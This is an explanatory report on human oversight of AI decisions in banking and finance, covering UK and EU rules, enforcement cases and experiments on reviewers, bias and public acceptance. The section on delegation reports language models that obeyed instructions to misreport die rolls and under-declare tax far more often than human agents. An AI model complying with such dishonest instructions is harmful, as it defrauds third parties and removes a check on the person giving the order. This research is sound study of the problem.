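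The remarks do not appear to come from a published speech, but official documents from the same year contain much the same argument. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that participants thought AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several also doubted that firms could keep validating models by understanding how they turn inputs into outputs. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a similar concern that human review would come under strain as firms adopted agents. Many of these people work for firms that would save money if regulators asked for less review.

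In its June 2026 consultation report, the FSB lists the belief "that human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that can weaken oversight, and warns of automation bias. Four of the report's 12 recommended practices concern governance of the whole organisation, including the role of the board and senior management, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The final report appeared in October, also with 12 practices, according to Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026).

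Breeden (2026) added the problem of speed in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June. Breeden described agents that trade, pay and shop for people by carrying out long sequences of actions, and called it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person in the loop for all of them. If an agent takes 40 small steps to book a holiday, a customer who has to approve each one saves little effort by using it.

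None of these documents argues for removing people. When nobody can fully explain a model, the FSB recommends compensating with measures such as closer human scrutiny, stricter limits on the model's use and more testing. It also prefers that firms set thresholds for acceptable performance before they see the results, since anyone who sets them afterwards can usually find a way to justify the results.

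One of the FSB's examples shows a sensible way to use human reviewers. A large international bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. Its AI agent looks for new patterns and proposes rules for detecting them, and fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. A team can review a few new rules properly, even though it could not review every signal. The bank reports that the agent helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% from the same period a year earlier, though other changes may explain part of the fall. The figure also does not account for honest customers whom a bad rule might block.

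The officials' argument is convincing for large numbers of small, reversible actions. It is weaker for rare and serious decisions, such as closing someone's account. A manager who is accountable for the whole system has a reason to reduce its error rate, but a customer affected by one of the remaining errors still needs someone to look at her case.

### The FCA's position and the enforcement record

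The FCA has so far declined to write special rules for AI. Insurance Business' *Generative AI poses governance dilemma for financial services, new report warns* reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, defended this in December 2025 on the grounds that the technology changes every three to six months. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Treasury likewise told MPs that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of AI. In May 2026 the FCA was collecting evidence from firms. The law firm Cooley, in *Busy Week for AI*, considered this a likely first step towards more formal guidance or rules.

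The Bank of England may be moving faster. Breeden warned in a June speech that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that better ones for governance and accountability may be needed. Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) calls this a potential shift after years of officials insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. The warning also qualifies the case for relying on senior managers, because the regime that makes them accountable is one of those existing frameworks.

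Kroll warns that after an algorithmic failure the FCA "will hold a designated Senior Manager personally accountable". This goes further than the law, which requires the regulator to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. It also goes further than enforcement to date, since neither the FCA nor the PRA appears to have publicly penalised a senior manager over an AI system.

The closest precedent comes from an ordinary IT project. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and many customers could not use them properly for weeks. The two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 the PRA also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. Among other things, the PRA criticised him for not obtaining sufficient assurance that the supplier was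 ready. The same reasoning could easily apply to a manager who relies on a supplier's assurances about AI.

Compliance managers have also faced personal penalties. In 2016, under an older set of rules, the FCA fined Steven Smith, the money laundering reporting officer of Sonali Bank's British subsidiary, £17,900 and banned him from such posts. He had reassured the board that the bank's controls worked, even though internal auditors had warned him of weaknesses.

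A later case looks more like the example of the faulty agent. In 2024 the FCA fined Starling Bank £29 million after the bank discovered that its automated screening had checked customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list since 2017. This time the FCA does not appear to have penalised any manager. There may have been good reasons, such as too little evidence against any one person, but a regime that relies mainly on fear of personal penalties has to impose some.

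### The customer's rights under data law

Data protection law gives customers some of the individual protection that the managers' regime lacks. Until February 2026, British law contained the same Article 22 as the EU's GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced it, and firms may now automate most important decisions about people without needing one of Article 22's exceptions. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, still face stricter conditions.

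A firm that automates an important decision must tell the person about it, let her comment on and contest it, and have a human intervene if she asks. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, a firm must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling the person, and ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count. The Act therefore keeps the distinction that decided the Uber drivers' case, but the distinction matters much less, because a firm without a genuine reviewer now has to provide safeguards instead of finding an exception to a ban.

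A British bank could therefore let an agent close a shopkeeper's account, and a person would have to look at the case only if she objected. A bank in the EU will need a person to intervene under Article 76 whether or not she objects. The British rule saves work on decisions that nobody disputes, but it does not help customers who don't know their rights.

In October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). A bank therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that no employee told the system to do what it did. The warning addresses companies, while the managers' regime also holds individuals responsible. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises financial firms to align the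 two sets of duties, so that whoever answers to the FCA for an AI system also knows what human review data law requires.

The two bodies of law cover different mistakes. In the example, the agent wrongly cleared customers, so none of them has a reason to complain, and only the regulator is likely to ask questions. If the agent had wrongly closed 360 accounts, customers would have complained to the bank within days.

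### Do people stay honest when a machine does the work?

The British regime assumes that a manager who has to answer for a machine will use it responsibly. Research gives some reason to doubt this, because people tend to behave worse when a machine carries out their wishes. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments.

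In the first main study, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so a report of six paid six cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. The second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to use the program, and about half did. The results were almost the same in both studies:

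| Who reported, and on what instructions | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant, without a program | 95% |
| A program following rules that stated which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on a set of examples that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program with a goal, set on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

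Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone can turn a dial towards profit, leave the details to the machine and still feel fairly honest, but cannot write a rule to report every roll of one as a six without seeing that it is a lie. The drop to 75% with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, suggests that handing over the task also has some effect of its own.

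In the third study, 390 participants wrote ordinary instructions. They asked for dishonesty about a quarter of the time, and there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from a language model than from a person. But the models complied more often when told to cheat fully. About half of the human agents, drawn from another 975 participants, refused such instructions, although they would have earned more by complying. Without added safeguards, three of the four language models complied with 98% of them and the fourth with 79%.

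In a similar experiment on tax, participants earned money and had to declare it, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. Köbis and colleagues report that when told to declare nothing, the language models obeyed in 61% of cases and people in 26%. Yet both declared the full income in 35% of cases. Many people compromised by declaring part of the income, which the models rarely did.

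The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the participant's own message, worked best. AI companies have since replaced all four models, so the measured rates of obedience are out of date. The studies of dials and rules used simple programs, so this does not affect their results.

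A bank manager can similarly tell an agent to close an alert only if the bank has verified the sender, or just tell it to cut the backlog by 40%. If she gives the second instruction, she can be sincerely surprised by how the agent carries it out. If her bonus depends on the backlog, she also has a reason not to look too closely. The bank loses another safeguard if the agent obeys, because a human analyst given the same order might refuse or report it.

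Conditions in the experiments differed from those in a bank. Reporting a six every time earned participants only 25 cents more than reporting truthfully, and nobody could fine or dismiss them. The results therefore don't show whether the threat of a personal penalty would keep managers honest. They do suggest that regulators should ask what goal a manager gave an agent, as well as which tests she ran. A bank can easily record her instructions, and a manager who knows that an investigator may read them will find it harder to stay vague.

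### Blame for the nearest person

The opposite worry is that someone who did nothing dishonest takes the blame for a machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many early accounts blamed the operators, but a light in the control room had misled them. It showed only that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, while the valve was stuck open.

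Elish studied a few well-known accidents, so she cannot say how often this happens, but it is easy to imagine in a bank. If an analyst has four minutes to approve each of an agent's closures, her name will be on all 360 wrong ones, even though she did not choose the agent, write its instructions or set her own caseload.

A duty of reasonable steps addresses much of this worry. It focuses the regulator on a manager who could have ordered tests, hired more analysts or switched the agent off. It also requires only what that manager could reasonably have done, so one who took sensible precautions should not be punished for a fault that nobody could have foreseen. A law that simply blamed whoever approved the output would provide neither protection.

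The duty works less well if the manager has formal authority but little real power. Suppose the money laundering reporting officer asks for two more analysts for the sampling and the executive committee refuses. If the agent then fails, she is still the person named in the statement of responsibilities. Her best protection is a written request that explains the risk, because it is evidence that she took a reasonable step and shows the regulator who refused. The regime also does little to stop the bank from dismissing the analyst, since an employer can blame a junior employee long before the regulator finishes investigating a senior one.

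## An experiment with 1,411 professionals: do reviewers correct a biased AI?

The EU and British rules both depend on people who can tell when AI is wrong. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether people notice and correct discrimination by an AI.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to. Some had no AI, some got advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a system that used both. The professionals followed the two systems equally often, and their review did not prevent discrimination.

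### Twelve pairs of applicants

The researchers first recruited 528 people from the general population of Italy and Germany in February 2023 to serve as applicants whose performance they could measure. Each person did two tasks. In the hiring task, they added up sets of four small numbers for five minutes and managed 61 sums on average. In the lending task, they imagined investing a loan of 100 points that grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. They could keep everything, but repaid 108 points on average.

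The researchers used these results to train four models, two for hiring and two for lending. Each predicted whether an applicant would be among the top 30%, using a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The "generic" models used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy from about 92% to 84.5% in lending and from 91% to 84.5% in hiring.

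That summer, human resources and banking professionals in the same two countries each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About four in five had at least three years' experience in their field. Those with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, such as a double plus for a high income. The characteristic grades came from LIME, a technique that estimates how much each characteristic raised or lowered a model's prediction. The researchers told the generic group that its system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

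The choices affected real payments, but nobody was paid for being fair. A human resources professional earned four points for every correct sum by one of the applicants she had chosen, minus the 100-point wage paid to that applicant. A banker received whatever one of her chosen borrowers had repaid. At €4.30 per 100 points, the average payment was €6.00 in human resources and €4.40 in banking.

### A small push in the direction of the AI

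| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Choices between women and men | Slightly favoured women | No clear bias | Shifted towards men |
| Choices between Italians and Germans | Only German professionals disfavoured Italians | Much the same | Shifted further against Italians |
| Correct sums by the people they hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums by the people the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
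| Points repaid by the people they lent to | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the people the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time, 4.2 percentage points more than an even split. Being Italian lowered an applicant's probability of being chosen by 2.8 points, though this could be due to chance, and coming from the professional's own country raised it by 3.5 points. Together, these estimates imply that German professionals chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44% of the time, and that Italian professionals did so about 51% of the time.

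With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still disfavoured Italians. With the generic AI, choices moved against both women and Italians. Bias against Italians increased more among Italian professionals, who had shown none without AI.

The evidence on gender is less clear. The researchers' conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the generic AI turned a preference for women into discrimination against them. The full report finds this reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female professionals. One passage in the report describes the overall result only as less discrimination against men.

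Professionals followed both systems equally often, but they followed neither very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, the error that Article 14 of the AI Act warns about. The systems could still affect discrimination because the professionals' own biases were also only a few points.

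The professionals earned less by ignoring the advice, because their choices were no better than random. A human resources professional who always followed the generic AI would have earned about €0.84 more. The real advantage may be smaller, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on.

The professionals' own preferences mattered about as much with AI as without it. The economist T. A. Khan had suggested that even an unbiased AI could help people discriminate more precisely, but the experiment found no sign of this. To see how the effect would work, suppose a manager hires a man over a woman unless she is at least two points better. If an accurate system gives the woman seven points and the man six, the manager hires the man. Without the system, the manager might misjudge them as eight and five and hire the woman.

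Participants also had little insight into how they used the AI. They rated the generic system as no less fair than the fair one, even though they had been told how it worked. Their self-reported reliance on the AI did not predict how often they followed it, so a firm cannot learn much by asking reviewers whether they trust the software too much.

### "A bank is there to make money"

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals. Most liked using AI to process data but were more cautious about letting it guide decisions. They generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. One banker, weighing the candidate's perspective against the bank's, said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

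Reviewers are therefore unlikely to correct a bias that seems to serve the company unless the company tells them to. The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A bank can provide the guidance fairly easily, but it can give feedback only on the loans it grants.

Many interviewees thought they were better than AI at judging personal qualities and at seeing how facts fit together, such as what a person's age suggests about their income. They assumed that the system added up the characteristics one by one, but a random forest can combine them. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified explanations, which were meant to help reviewers, encouraged this mistake.

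### What the experiment left out

The payments were small, and adding up numbers online is a poor substitute for a job. Some professionals objected that income was hardly relevant to hiring. The researchers excluded people who failed questions about how the experiment worked, about a third of those who started, so the remaining participants may have understood the AI better than ordinary staff would. No participant had a manager to answer to or had been asked to look for discrimination.

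The experiment's most important limit is that the reviewers saw only facts the AI also had. Unlike the tractor dealer's reviewer, they could not ask anyone for more.

Research on German banks suggests that such extra facts matter. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes a traffic-light system in which green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a caseworker suggested processing their application by hand. Parental leave lowers income temporarily, which a fixed rule may not take into account. The study relies on interviews and does not measure how often analysts improve decisions. The banks mostly used fixed rules rather than AI that learns from data.

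Bias is probably hard to notice in real firms too, because a pattern of this kind does not show in a single file. A firm would need to examine about 1,100 choices between a woman and a man to have an 80% chance of detecting a tilt of 4.2 points. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish reviewing individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone examines many decisions together and can have the system changed.

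### When review adds errors

When a decision is simply right or wrong, the effect of review is easy to calculate. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share d of its errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct outputs. The share of wrong decisions after review is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she creates. The table assumes that she corrects 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. The last column gives the highest rate of wrong overrides at which review would do no harm.

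| AI's error rate | Error rate after review | Highest harmless rate of wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11.55% | 7.1% |
| 5% | 5.85% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 3.57% | 0.4% |

The same reviewer who improves a poor system makes a good one worse. At an AI error rate of 5%, she corrects 20 of the 50 errors in 1,000 cases but creates about 28 new ones. Her corrections equal her new errors when the AI's error rate is f/(d + f), or about 7%. Below that rate, she creates more errors than she corrects unless she becomes more careful about overriding the AI or better at finding its errors.

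This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they often are not. In the 5% example, review is still worthwhile if each error the reviewer corrects would have done at least 1.4 times as much harm as each one she creates. A bank may reasonably decide that this condition is met if her corrections save honest customers from losing their accounts and her mistakes only lead to a few extra questions.

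Review also works better if the bank concentrates it where errors are common. In the earlier example of the EU rule, 600 of the 3,000 recommended refusals (20%) were wrong. This reviewer would correct 240 of them and create 72 new errors, leaving 432 errors. If she also reviewed 97,000 recommended acceptances that were nearly all correct, she would wrongly refuse about 2,900 applicants. This is another reason to treat acceptances differently from refusals, even though Article 76 requires human intervention in both.

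A 2023 experiment with radiologists provides real figures for the formula. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with advice from an AI, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. If the advice were wrong in 30% of cases, inexperienced radiologists would be wrong about 38% of the time, more often than the AI, and very experienced ones about 29% of the time.

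These radiologists showed automation bias, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study mostly ignored good advice. One plausible reason for the difference is how qualified each group felt. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), explains that people tend to defer to a system when the data are complex and they feel unable to challenge it. Human resources staff and bankers are used to judging applicants and trust themselves to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A bank therefore cannot know whether its reviewers trust AI too much or too little without measuring it.

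### Rare errors are easier to miss

The formula assumes that a reviewer's ability to find errors stays the same as the AI improves, but that ability may decline. A better system leaves fewer obvious errors, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images contained one, the students missed 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the proportion. Taking the majority vote of seven students made this worse, because a majority vote is usually wrong when most individual answers are wrong. A second reviewer therefore offers weak protection against errors that both reviewers have stopped expecting.

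People who expect few errors also raise fewer false alarms. A reviewer of a very accurate AI may therefore do little harm and little good, while the firm still pays the full cost of the review.

Two AI systems can also need different amounts of review even when they are almost equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. A buyer should therefore ask both how often a product is right and how well it identifies the cases it is likely to get wrong.

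### Test cases with known answers

One of the more promising remedies is to give reviewers more experience of errors. Epping and colleagues tried this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the ordinary images. The researchers mixed in test images with known answers and told participants afterwards whether they had been right. When half of the test images were cancerous, instead of 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images. Asking them for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

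A bank could mix old files into a reviewer's queue, half of them with wrong recommendations, and tell her the right answer after she decides. Labelling cells is simpler than judging a customer, so the bank would have to check that the method also works with customer files. Even if it didn't, the test files would still be useful for measuring d and f, which few firms are likely to know.

With 100 wrong recommendations, the bank could estimate a correction rate of 40% to within about ten points. It would need about 1,100 correct recommendations to measure a wrong-override rate of 3% to within one point. Reviewing all 1,200 files at ten minutes each would take 200 hours, which is manageable if the bank spreads the work across a whole team.

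### Deciding first, and other changes to the job

A reviewer can also decide before she sees the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that this reduces over-reliance. But deciding first takes about as long as doing the work without AI, so a bank would probably reserve it for serious decisions or a random sample of cases.

Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. An explanation that cites the tractor dealer's shared address gives a reviewer a fact she could check in a minute, whereas a list of the weights behind a risk score does not.

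A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In another experiment, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. Firms should therefore judge a new interface by how many planted errors reviewers find with it, because reviewers' satisfaction is weak evidence of their accuracy.

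Evidence is mixed on whether giving reviewers more time would help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites experiments in which time pressure made people rely more on automated advice and others in which it made them rely less. Reviewers need enough time to read the file, but more time alone may not make them more critical.

There is modest evidence that training helps. In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, people's choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations. That is a useful gain for little effort, but most of the bias remained. More basic training may also be needed, since HIIG found that some bank employees did not know whether their lending system used AI or fixed rules.

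None of this helps if reviewers have no real power. EDPS gives the example of an algorithm that a British regulator used in 2020 to standardise school exam grades. It gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the outside advisory group could not change how the regulator applied it. The law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the EDPS paper, *effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), lists freedom from fear of repercussions as another condition for effective oversight. The Platform Work Directive already gives reviewers this protection.

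*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that, where a firm measures reviewers' speed, overriding the AI should not harm their careers. It also recommends that reviewers give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that someone audit a sample of their agreements. The Joint Research Centre found that some professionals departed from the fair AI to suit their own preferences, which suggests that firms should audit overrides too. Auditing only overrides would discourage them, so firms should audit agreements and overrides at similar rates.

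### Which cases people should see

When AI sends only the hard cases to people, the selection can affect their judgement. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), Pesenti, Teso and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies that a model had passed on. Participants who saw mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than those who saw a balanced mix. The researchers think the participants may have distrusted a long run of identical answers, as students do in a multiple-choice exam.

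A bank reviewer who has confirmed ten refusals in a row might overturn the eleventh just because the run seems too long. Mixing in other cases might prevent this. The effect on trained bank staff could be smaller, though, because the experiment tested volunteers on galaxies.

Dividing the work between a model and a human expert can still help. Pesenti and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the two together did better than either alone. The more discouraging experiments also had some good results. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. The fair AI removed the professionals' gender bias even though they largely ignored its recommendations. This suggests that a firm may gain more by correcting the system than by asking reviewers to compensate for its flaws.

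It may also be worth keeping some ordinary review of cases that AI has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on SNAP, the American food aid programme, to see how many jurisdictions could reduce payment errors to a target. If reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 24 did so by adding ordinary review. If reviewers corrected all the real errors flagged, the numbers rose to 21 and 27. They also rose to 21 and 27 if the AI detected every error it could in principle find, so in this simulation better reviewing helped as many jurisdictions reach the target as better detection did.

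## Nine surveys on when the public accepts a firm's automated decision

A human reviewer who corrects few errors may still be useful to a firm if her presence makes customers more willing to accept its decisions. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, looked for such effects in nine surveys of 4,227 people in the United States. Mentioning a human overseer did not increase acceptance. The chance to appeal made unwelcome decisions more acceptable, but no safeguard came close to offsetting the drop in acceptance when decisions used race.

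### How the surveys worked

Kirsten Martin, who studies business ethics, and Ari Waldman, a law professor, recruited respondents on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each respondent read 20 to 30 short invented cases that software had assembled from randomly chosen parts. After each case, they moved a slider to show how far they agreed with the statement "This decision is legitimate." The slider ran from −100 to +100, but they could not see the numbers. The paper uses Suchman's definition of legitimacy, but respondents had to decide for themselves what the word meant.

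Because the parts varied independently, the researchers could estimate how many points each one added or took away. The table shows the parts of one case, which respondents saw as a short text without labels.

| Part | What the respondent read | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Software chooses the songs that a music app such as Spotify suggests to a user, based on the user's predicted tastes | Choosing online ads, taking down videos, hiring, paying insurance claims |
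| Outcome | "a user hears songs that are totally different from those that they like" | The songs are similar to those the user likes |
| Input | "It turns out, the decision was partly based on their race and ethnicity" | The day of the week, or the person's online activity, searches and purchases |
| Safeguard | An outside firm audits the system every year "to ensure automated decisions are not biased" | Notice that a computer decided, an appeal to a review board, a professional overseer, an impact assessment |

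Most surveys left out some of these parts, so that a strong one such as race would not drown out the others.

| Survey | Who decided | Parts added to the decision | Respondents | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | Outcome, input | 412 | −17.1 |
| 2 | Computer | None | 384 | 25.5 |
| 3 | Computer | Outcome | 417 | 14.1 |
| 4 | Computer | Input | 517 | −14.1 |
| 5 | Computer | Safeguard | 520 | 18.6 |
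| 6 | Computer | Input, safeguard | 469 | −11.4 |
| 7 | Computer | Outcome, input | 538 | −20.7 |
| 8 | Computer | Outcome, input, safeguard | 470 | −9.8 |
| 9 | Computer | Outcome, safeguard | 500 | 19.3 |

The average was negative in every survey that mentioned an input and positive in all the others. Whether a person or a computer made the decision mattered much less. In surveys 1 and 7, which had the same parts, respondents rated the computer's decisions only 3.5 points lower than people's.

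### What people expect before they hear the outcome

In a separate test, 1,024 people had rated hiring and insurance as the most important of the five decisions, and ads and music as the least important. The ratings in Surveys 2 and 3 suggest that people have quite different expectations for these two pairs of decisions.

| Decisions | No outcome mentioned | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
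| Ads and music | about 51 | 50 | −9 |
| Hiring and insurance | about 4 | 23 | −3 |

People seem to assume that a music app works, so a good playlist does not raise their rating of it and a bad one surprises them. They expect much less of automated hiring. Telling them that the applicant did not get the job lowers the rating by only about seven points, because it was already close to zero. A bank that uses software to close accounts probably starts with a similarly low rating.

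Across all decisions in Survey 3, a bad outcome lowered acceptance by 43.9 points compared with a good one. The drop was smaller, between 15 and 27 points, in the computer surveys that also gave respondents other things to consider.

Martin and Waldman conclude that people find the use of an algorithm less legitimate the more a decision matters, but their figures suggest that the algorithm may not be the reason. Important decisions scored 23.3 points lower than unimportant ones when a computer made them, and 25.7 points lower when people did. Respondents may be harder to satisfy when a job or an insurance payment is at stake.

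### What race does to a good outcome

Across five surveys, acceptance was 39.6 to 46.6 points lower when the decision used race than when it used online activity. Using the day of the week, an arbitrary factor, lowered acceptance by 23 to 35 points. Whether people or a computer decided again made little difference. Using race lowered acceptance by 40.3 points when people decided and by 42.4 points when a computer did.

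Respondents thought worse of a firm that hired someone partly because of race than of one that turned someone down for unstated reasons. Favourable decisions averaged −34 when the case mentioned race, while unfavourable decisions averaged −4 when the case mentioned no input.

The wording probably made this effect larger, because "it turns out" suggests that a scandal has been uncovered. A real firm is unlikely to tell an applicant that it considered her race, and Uber's drivers had to go to court to learn what had counted against them. A model can also pick up race indirectly, for instance from a postcode, and the surveys did not test whether people object as strongly to the use of postcodes. The penalty is therefore best understood as the public's reaction to finding out that a firm considered race.

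People who work with a biased system may also mind the bias less. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rated the biased AI no less fair than the other AI.

### An appeal helps those who lose

The next table gives the effect of each safeguard in points, compared with merely notifying people that a computer made the decision.

| Safeguard | Safeguard only (Survey 5) | With an outcome (Survey 9) | With an input (Survey 6) | With both (Survey 8) |
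|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.5 | +8.3 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Yearly outside audit | −3.0 | +3.0 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Professional overseer | −6.5 | −0.4 | −2.8 | +0.3 |
| Impact assessment | −6.6 | −4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 |

All the effects in Surveys 6 and 8 could be due to chance, as could the overseer's effect in Survey 9. The appeal was the only safeguard that clearly helped in both of the other surveys. The audit lowered ratings in one of them and raised ratings by the same amount in the other, so a firm should not rely on either figure.

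Martin and Waldman had not expected an overseer or an impact assessment to lower ratings. Such safeguards may lower ratings by reminding people that something could go wrong. Cases with only a safeguard averaged 18.6, compared with 25.5 for cases with no further information. When respondents were also told of a bad outcome or a dubious input, cases with safeguards averaged higher than those without. These comparisons are rough because different groups of people rated the cases.

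The appeal raised the average for bad outcomes from −4.1 to 17.9 but for good outcomes only from 33.2 to 35.8, which narrowed the gap from about 37 points to about 18. This makes sense, since someone who got the job has nothing to appeal against. For a rejected applicant, an appeal means that the decision is not yet final and that the firm admits it could be wrong.

That comparison is between cases with an appeal and cases with no safeguard, so part of the 22-point gain for bad outcomes might be an effect that any reassuring sentence would have. Survey 9 allows a rough check. Its average advantage for an appeal over notice was 8.3 points. If an appeal made no difference for good outcomes, its advantage for bad ones would be about 17 points, so most of the 22-point gain probably comes from the appeal.

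An appeal did far less to improve the ratings of decisions that used race. In one of the paper's comparisons, it raised them by about ten points, to between −25 and −33. In another, it made no clear difference. A review board can correct a mistake about one applicant, but reversing one rejection doesn't stop the system from considering race for everyone else.

Audits were unlikely to increase acceptance in these cases. In the playlist example, respondents read that race influenced the decision and also that a yearly audit prevents bias, so a sensible reader would conclude that the audit had failed. Surveys 6 and 8 therefore measure how people react to a safeguard that has visibly failed, and they provide little evidence of how people would react to one that kept race out of the system.

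### Government decisions and the human overseer

A human overseer did much better in Waldman and Martin's companion study of public policy decisions, *Governing algorithmic decisions*. They asked 294 people to rate decisions by a computer and 305 others to rate similar decisions by a group of people. The cases concerned repairing potholes, funding schools, assigning police patrols, granting health services and releasing prisoners on parole. Each case stated the share of decisions that had proved wrong, from 10% to 50%.

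Compared with notice alone, a professional overseer raised the score by 11.1 points, and having neither notice nor an overseer lowered it by 23.0 points. Computer decisions with an overseer averaged 8.9, compared with −8.7 for decisions by people alone. The overseer made no clear difference for decisions about potholes but added 19 points for decisions about parole.

The stated error rates may explain why the overseer helped here. Someone who has just read that 30% of parole decisions were wrong can easily see why an overseer is needed. People may also trust a government's overseer more than one who depends on a company for her salary. The two studies differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

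Respondents were also more forgiving of errors by computers than by people. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the error rate led to a drop of 10.8 points when a computer decided and 14.8 when people did. This seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, but respondents only read about the errors, and they may have believed that a computer with a high error rate was still doing a hard job well.

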